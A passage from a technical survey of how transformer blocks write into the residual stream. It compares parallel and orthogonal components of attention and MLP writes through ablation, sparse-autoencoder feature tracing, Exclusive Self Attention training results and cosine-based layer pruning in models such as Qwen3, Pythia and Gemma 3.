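GPT-2 does have something similar to late depletion if one looks only at outputs. Gurnee and colleagues found a sudden shift in the final layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models towards neurons that lower the logits of a particular group of tokens, such as years. These neurons were active far more often when the next token did belong to that group. They seem to moderate predictions that are plausible but uncertain. Such neurons could be active in a model's last layers even where the layer as a whole writes in the stream's direction.

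### Following features from one layer to the next

Sparse autoencoders allow an even finer comparison, between single features. If Patrawala and colleagues are right about propose and reject, an autoencoder trained on one layer's output will mix features that last with features that the next layer will remove. They suggest this may be why many features seem only loosely related to the text where they are active, though they have not tested that either.

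One way to trace features between layers is to match those with similar directions. Droste and colleagues tested this on their Pythia-160M triples of stream, written and resulting features. When the written and resulting features had a cosine of at least 0.7, removing the written feature had a strong effect on the resulting one in 70 percent of cases, compared with 14.5 percent of all triples. A high cosine is therefore a useful sign that a block has written a feature directly, but these cases made up only 6 percent of the strong effects, so matching by direction misses most of them.

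A cosine between two directions can miss an effect because a feature may depend on several contributions at once. Suppose a feature becomes active when the stream's component along its direction exceeds 1. A vector already in the stream has length 3 and a cosine of 0.2 with that direction, so it contributes 0.6. A block then writes a vector of length 2 with a cosine of 0.25, which contributes 0.5. Together they reach 1.1, so the feature becomes active. Removing the block's write would make it inactive, even though neither cosine is above 0.25.

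Features already in the stream also influence what the MLP writes. In a smaller test, Droste and colleagues removed features from the stream, and in 92 percent of 4,096 pairs this strongly affected the paired feature in the MLP's write. They picked the highest-ranked pairs, so the share would probably be lower for random pairs.

The autoencoders may cause some of the missed links. Those trained for Pythia keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, so a feature can be dropped because another has become stronger than it, even if its own strength in the stream has barely changed.

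Matching by direction worked better in Gemma 3 4B than in Pythia. Droste and colleagues tested the 30,000 most promising Gemma triples and found 12,139 strong effects. In 54 percent of these, the resulting feature had a cosine below 0.7 with both of the others, compared with 88 percent in Pythia. With a cutoff of 0.4, the shares were 19 percent in Gemma and 62 percent in Pythia. But the Gemma test covered only the top-ranked triples and used different autoencoders, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the model.

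## What happens when the parallel or orthogonal part is changed

A cosine describes the angle between a write and the residual stream, but not how much the model depends on either part of the write. To find that out, researchers have to change one part and see what happens to the predictions. He and colleagues did this in trained models by replacing each write $u$ with

$$\tilde u = s_\parallel\, rc\,h + s_\perp\, u_\perp.$$

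Setting both scales to 1 leaves the model unchanged. Setting $s_\parallel = 0$ and keeping $s_\perp = 1$ removes the parallel part, and swapping the two values removes the orthogonal part. Each edit was applied in every layer at once, to either the attention writes or the MLP writes, and did not change the weights.

### Scaling the two parts in a trained model

On Wikipedia text, removing the orthogonal part of Qwen3-1.7B's attention writes raised perplexity by tens of thousands, and removing it from MLP writes raised perplexity by millions. Even small changes to $s_\perp$ raised perplexity steeply. Changes to $s_\parallel$ had a much smaller effect, especially in attention writes. MLP writes were the most sensitive, and perplexity rose quickly once $s_\parallel$ left the range from 0 to 1.

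In the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel part of MLP writes raised the loss on web text by 0.12, which corresponds to about 12 percent higher perplexity. Removing the orthogonal part raised the loss by 16. A model that gave equal probability to all of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12, so the edited model did much worse than guessing at random.

Removing the orthogonal part should badly damage the model for geometric reasons alone. If every attention write loses its orthogonal part, attention can only lengthen or shorten the stream at each token, so everything a token picks up from the rest of the text has to pass through one number per attention block. An MLP without an orthogonal part can't change the stream's direction either. Removing the orthogonal part is therefore close to deleting the blocks, and the resulting damage is weak evidence about the particular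 directions they write in. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that orthogonal directions handle subtle semantic processing.

The two removals also differ in size. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel part changed the attention write by 25 percent of its length on average. This fraction equals $|c|$, the absolute value of the cosine, so the average $|c|$ for attention writes in this model is about 0.25. Removing the orthogonal part instead would change the write by 95 percent of its length. The steep response to small changes in $s_\perp$ is better evidence that the asymmetry is real than the two removals are, because those changes can alter the write by as little as removing the parallel part does.

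Another of their experiments serves as an unintended control. They split the MLP's neuron activations into groups, each as long as the residual stream vector, and removed the part of each group parallel to the stream. The loss rose by only 0.03. But the order of neurons in an MLP is arbitrary, so matching the fifth neuron with the fifth coordinate is meaningless, and the edit probably removed little more than projecting out a random direction would have. Removing the parallel part of the actual MLP write raised the loss about four times as much.

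### Why the parallel part is not idle

Removing the parallel part of attention's writes lowered the average score on seven reasoning and common-sense tasks from 61.61 to 59.16 percent in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model, the average fell from 73.42 to 70.70 percent. These differences are approximate because He and colleagues compared this edit with separate unedited runs that they don't list. The effect varied by task in the smaller model, where the score on BoolQ (yes/no questions) fell by about 6 points and the score on OpenBookQA (science questions) rose by 1 point.

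A single parallel part has little effect on the next block. In the running example with $r = 0.3$ and $c = -0.2$, removing it changes the turning angle only from 17.4 to 16.4 degrees. But small rescalings multiply over many layers. If the parallel part lengthens the stream by 2.5 percent in each of 28 layers, the initial vector's contribution doubles in length, so removing the parallel parts halves its weight relative to later writes.

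Large negative parallel parts may help explain why MLP writes tolerate the least scaling. When the parallel part is scaled by $s_\parallel$, the component along the old stream becomes $(1 + s_\parallel rc)h$. If a write almost cancels the stream, $rc$ is close to −1, so doubling the parallel part roughly reverses the stream instead of almost cancelling it. As described earlier, late MLPs in some models cancel massive activations in a similar way. He and colleagues did not test whether tokens with these activations cause the damage.

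Their results also can't distinguish amplification from erasure, because their ratio of the two parts drops the sign of $c$ and their edits scale positive and negative parallel parts together. If they had removed the parallel part only where $c$ was negative, and then only where it was positive, they could have shown which of the two the model relies on.

He and colleagues see further support in compressed versions of Qwen3-4B. They compared each compressed block's write with the original. Ranking four compression methods by the error orthogonal to the original write put them in order of quality, but ranking them by the parallel error did not. However, "parallel" here means parallel to the original write, not to the stream. An error parallel to that write could be almost entirely orthogonal to the stream, so the finding concerns a different split.

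### Comparing attention with the token's own value

He and colleagues also edited attention at an earlier stage, before its output matrix. At that point, attention has computed a weighted average of value vectors,

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} v_s,$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$. Here they split $o_t$ relative to the token's own value $v_t$ instead of the incoming state. Some of $o_t$ lies along $v_t$ because the token attends to itself, which contributes $A_{tt}v_t$. The values of other tokens may also point partly in that direction.

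Suppose a token's own value is (2, 0), another token's value is (1, 2), and each gets a weight of 0.5. The average is (1.5, 1), of which (1, 0) comes from the token itself. Removing everything parallel to the token's own value leaves (0, 1). Removing only the other token's parallel contribution leaves (1, 1). Setting the token's weight on itself to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to one gives (1, 2).

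| Edit | Result in the example | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 1) | 61.61 | 73.42 |
| Remove the whole parallel part | (0, 1) | 53.41 | 63.42 |
| Remove other tokens' parallel part | (1, 1) | 60.10 | 73.31 |
| Set the weight on itself to zero and rescale | (1, 2) | 39.17 | 40.68 |

*Edits to attention's average of value vectors, and the average score in percent on seven tasks.*

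The average falls by only 1.5 points in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger one when the token's contribution to itself is kept, compared with 8 to 10 points when it is removed. The last edit does the most damage, possibly because it can rescale the weights so much. If a token gives itself a weight of 0.9, the edit multiplies the weights of all other tokens by ten.

These edits behave differently from those on the residual stream because attention's output matrix maps $v_t$ to a new direction, which can have any angle with the incoming state. Removing a component along $v_t$ may therefore change the write's orthogonal part and leave its parallel part alone. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing other tokens' parallel part changed the attention write by 49 percent of its length, compared with 25 percent for removing the write's own parallel part. Yet in the two larger models, removing other tokens'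 parallel part did less damage on the seven tasks, so the length of an edit is evidently a poor guide to its effect.

The other tokens' parallel part is not entirely redundant, although He and colleagues call it that. They also tested Llama 3.2 3B on RULER, a set of 13 tests that involve finding and combining information in long texts. Removing this part completely lowered accuracy from 87 to 76 percent at 4,000 tokens and from 79 to 62 percent at 12,000. Halving it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 and 2.4 points. At 4,000 tokens, halving it also made little difference in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points in the smaller ones.

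### Training with orthogonal writes only

An edit to a finished model disrupts weights that training adjusted to work together. Another way to test the parallel part is to leave it out from the start. Oh and colleagues trained image classifiers in which every block computes its output as usual, but the network adds only the orthogonal part:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + u_\perp.$$

They trained vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of small patches. On ImageNet-1k, the accuracy of the larger model, ViT-B, rose from 71.09 to 75.45 percent. The smaller model, ViT-S, rose from 67.42 to 70.17 percent, although its ordinary version varied by about 2 points between runs.

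Oh and colleagues argue that this rule pushes blocks to contribute new directions. But an orthogonal write need not contain any new feature and can even delete one. In the earlier toy example, the write $-3f_1 + 2.25f_2$ turned $3f_1 + 4f_2$ into $6.25f_2$. After normalisation, this is the same state that the write $-3f_1$ would have produced. An orthogonal write of the right length can turn the stream to any direction less than 90 degrees away. The rule mainly takes away control over the stream's length, because orthogonal writes can never shorten it.

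Under the orthogonal rule, the cosine between the stream and a block's full output first dipped and then rose, usually above zero, whereas in ordinary training it fell, often below zero. The network discards the parallel part before the addition, so the rise doesn't mean that the blocks had started to amplify the stream. The training loss hardly depends on the discarded part, which can therefore drift without being useful. In such a model, the cosine of the write is zero by design, whatever the cosine of the raw output.

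The gains were much smaller in ResNets, an older type of image network. A 34-layer ResNet improved from 64.61 to 65.46 percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but the outputs of its last block had grown very large during training. When Oh and colleagues added a normalisation before the classifier, the ordinary network reached 65.88 percent and the orthogonal one 65.83. The benefit here seems to have come from limiting the length of these outputs.

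In a narrower test on language models, He and colleagues trained GPT-style models on about 105 billion tokens, removing the parallel part of the attention writes and leaving the MLP writes unchanged. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 58.5 to 58.8 percent with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 60.2 to 60.9 percent with 2.7 billion. When they instead removed the part of the attention writes parallel to the token's own value vector, the gains were 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points.

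### Exclusive Self Attention

The larger gains come from a method that Zhai (2026) had proposed earlier in the year in *Exclusive Self Attention*. Zhai measured the cosine between a head's output and the token's own value in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The cosine was high on average and tended to increase with depth, because tokens attended to themselves a good deal and because the values of different tokens in a text tended to point in similar directions.

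Zhai considers this wasteful. The stream already carries information about the current token to the MLP, so attention could concentrate on the context. Exclusive Self Attention (XSA) therefore subtracts the component along the token's own value in every head:

$$z_t = o_t - \frac{o_t \cdot v_t}{|v_t|^2}\,v_t.$$

In the example above, XSA turns (1.5, 1) into (0, 1). *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) points out that this differs from reducing the token's attention to itself. Removing only the token's own contribution would give (0.5, 1), but XSA also removes the 0.5 that came from the other token. To get (0, 1) by changing only the token's attention to itself, that weight would have to be −0.25, since −0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0, 1). Ordinary attention weights can't be negative, so XSA can produce combinations that a standard head can't.

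Zhai trained models with 0.7, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. Their average scores on eight tasks rose by 0.26, 1.03 and 1.36 points, respectively. The smallest gain could easily be noise, because one of the tasks, OpenBookQA, has only 500 questions, so its score alone has a standard error of about 2 points. The lower training and validation losses at all three sizes are more convincing. The advantage also held at four learning rates and grew as Zhai lengthened the training texts from 512 to 16,384 tokens.

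Part of XSA's benefit could come from a side effect. If a head attends only to its own token, then $o_t = v_t$ and XSA's output is exactly zero. This lets a head write nothing when no update is needed, which ordinary models often achieve with attention sinks. Zhai added learned sink tokens to both kinds of model and XSA kept its advantage, so the side effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

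Other attempts have had mixed results. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes an entry in a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Standard XSA narrowly missed the target in every run, but a version in which each head learns how much to subtract reached it. At 1.4 billion parameters, He and colleagues got a lower loss from complete removal than from a learned gate. These results don't directly conflict, because their gate could change from token to token, while the competition's was a single number per head.

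### What training gains say about ordinary models

Removing the whole component along a token's own value from a finished model lowers its average score by 8 to 10 points, but models trained that way from the start do slightly better than ordinary ones. A model trained without a component can learn to perform the same function in another way, and perhaps learn it more efficiently, so a gain from such training does not show that ordinary models don't use the component.

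The image models support this. Oh and colleagues trained ViT-S for 300 epochs with one kind of write and for another 300 with the same kind or the other:

| First 300 epochs | Next 300 epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 92.78 | 74.22 | 53.24 |
| Ordinary | Orthogonal | 92.88 | 74.02 | 52.14 |
| Orthogonal | Ordinary | 93.89 | 75.63 | 54.58 |
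| Orthogonal | Orthogonal | 94.10 | 75.38 | 53.88 |

*Accuracy in percent on three image datasets.*

Starting with orthogonal writes helped regardless of what came later, but switching an ordinary model to them didn't help consistently. On two of the datasets, the best results came from models that got the parallel part back halfway through training, which suggests that this part isn't simply harmful or useless. Leaving it out seems to help most early in training, when the network is still forming its representations.

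*Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a prize-winning clothes-folding robot, states that when its developer added XSA to an already trained model, the loss got much worse at first and then recovered quickly with further training. The evidence is only anecdotal because the developer ran no comparison without XSA, but it suggests that the model had been using the component XSA removes and could be trained to work without it.

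XSA might also help because any restriction on a head's output acts as useful regularisation, even if the token's own value is not a special direction. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) controls for this by subtracting the component along a fixed random direction in each head. If XSA helps and the control does not, regularisation alone can't explain the gain. However, the control usually removes much less of a head's output than XSA does.

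None of the language-model training experiments removed the parallel part of MLP writes. In the Qwen models described earlier, MLPs are the blocks that write against the stream in the middle layers, and changes to the parallel part harmed Qwen3-1.7B most when made in MLPs. We therefore don't know whether a language model can be trained to work without the negative cosines that researchers have interpreted as erasure.

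### Whether cosine scores predict the damage from removing a layer

If the orthogonal part matters most, layers that barely turn the stream should be the safest to remove. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this using the cosine between a layer's input and output, which measures the turning angle, rather than $c$. This cosine was only weakly or moderately correlated with the accuracy lost when they removed single layers. It accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in accuracy loss in Pythia, where the correlation was strongest, and about 2 percent in OLMo.

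Residual cosine similarity would probably not do better on its own, because it leaves out the size of the write. Even together, $r$ and $c$ don't show whether the model needs the direction of the orthogonal part for the task. For example, two layers can turn the stream by the same angle, one towards the right answer and the other in a direction that the output layer ignores.

The effect of removing a layer also depends heavily on the task, which the cosine score can't capture because it ranks layers in nearly the same order on every dataset. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41 percent on the maths problems in MathInstruct, but by only about 1 percent on the programming tasks in CodeAlpaca. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy on the maths problems by about 25 percent and reduced it on the programming tasks by about 6 percent.

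Cosine scores still have some practical value. Hinostroza and colleagues compared several methods of removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B, with a separate removal for each of eight tasks. The full model's accuracy averaged 70.0 percent. The average fell to 67.5 percent when they chose what to remove by its measured effect on accuracy, and to 59.5 percent when they used the cosine score. But the cosine score beat most of the other methods, including one based on perplexity (54.9 percent), and took about 9 minutes, compared with 4.6 hours for measuring accuracy.

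The accuracy-based choice also depends on having suitable data. When the researchers chose layers once for all tasks, it reached 65.0 percent with examples from all eight tasks but only 50.2 percent with general web text, while choosing by cosine score gave results near 60 percent with any data they tried. Brief finetuning reduced the differences, and even random choices were competitive after a quarter of the layers were removed. When they removed half the layers, the accuracy-based choice was clearly better again.

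### Effects that pass through later blocks

A cosine can also miss a write's importance because much of its effect may be indirect. Number the writes in the order in which the model adds them, and remove write $k$ at one token. The final state at that token becomes

$$\bar h_L = h_L - u_k + \sum_{j>k} (\bar u_j - u_j),$$

where $\bar u_j$ is what the later block writes after the removal. The term $-u_k$ is the direct effect, and the sum is the downstream effect. The removal can also change the states of later tokens, through attention. Anything computed from $u_k$ and the stream in a normal run, including $c$ and the logits that $u_k$ contributes, describes only the direct effect.

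The downstream effect of removing a write can be far larger than the direct effect. Suppose the stream is $10f_1$ and a block writes $0.5f_2$, so $r$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 0. A neuron in a later MLP detects even small amounts of $f_2$ and writes $6f_3$ in response. Removing the block's write takes away $0.5f_2$ directly and $6f_3$ downstream, which is twelve times as long. The downstream effect can also counteract the direct one. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's write, the next layer partly restored it.

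Because of such downstream effects, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that researchers have to judge each interpretability method by its results. The last MLP is an exception because no blocks follow it. The sum above is then empty, and the MLP's direct effect, including the final normalisation, is its total effect.

Nishikawa and colleagues measured total effects in the 24-layer Pythia-410M by suppressing either all attention writes or all MLP writes from a chosen layer onward. They recorded the new rank of the intact model's most likely token and the change in the prediction's entropy. The table gives their results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when".

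| First layer suppressed | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

*Effect of suppressing all writes of one type from a given layer onward. A rank of 1 means that the most likely token did not change.*

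The original top token fell to rank 29,138 when every MLP was suppressed, but only to rank 29 when all but the first layer's MLP were suppressed. The attention blocks above that MLP ran in both cases, so the difference includes any effect its write had through them.

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the model's choice of token depends more directly on the MLPs than on attention. For this prompt, the ranks support this conclusion only when suppression starts in the early layers. When it started at layer 12 or 16, the original top token ranked higher without the MLPs than without attention. However, the entropy changed far more without the MLPs, so the later MLPs seem to affect how certain the prediction is more than which token ranks first. The evidence comes from only one small model and two prompts. Suppressing so many writes may also give the remaining blocks inputs unlike any they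 received in training, a problem that also applies to the edits by He and colleagues.

In another experiment, they suppressed attention writes at every position except the last, again from a chosen layer onward. In the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods", the prediction after "recognition" normally had an entropy of 2.07. Suppressing attention from layer 0 raised this to 3.34, but suppressing it from layer 1 raised it to 9.84. Keeping layer 0's attention write made the disturbance much worse, so its effect depended on whether later attention blocks were running. Hinostroza and colleagues observed a similar dependence in larger models, where removing one whole layer could make another more or less important.
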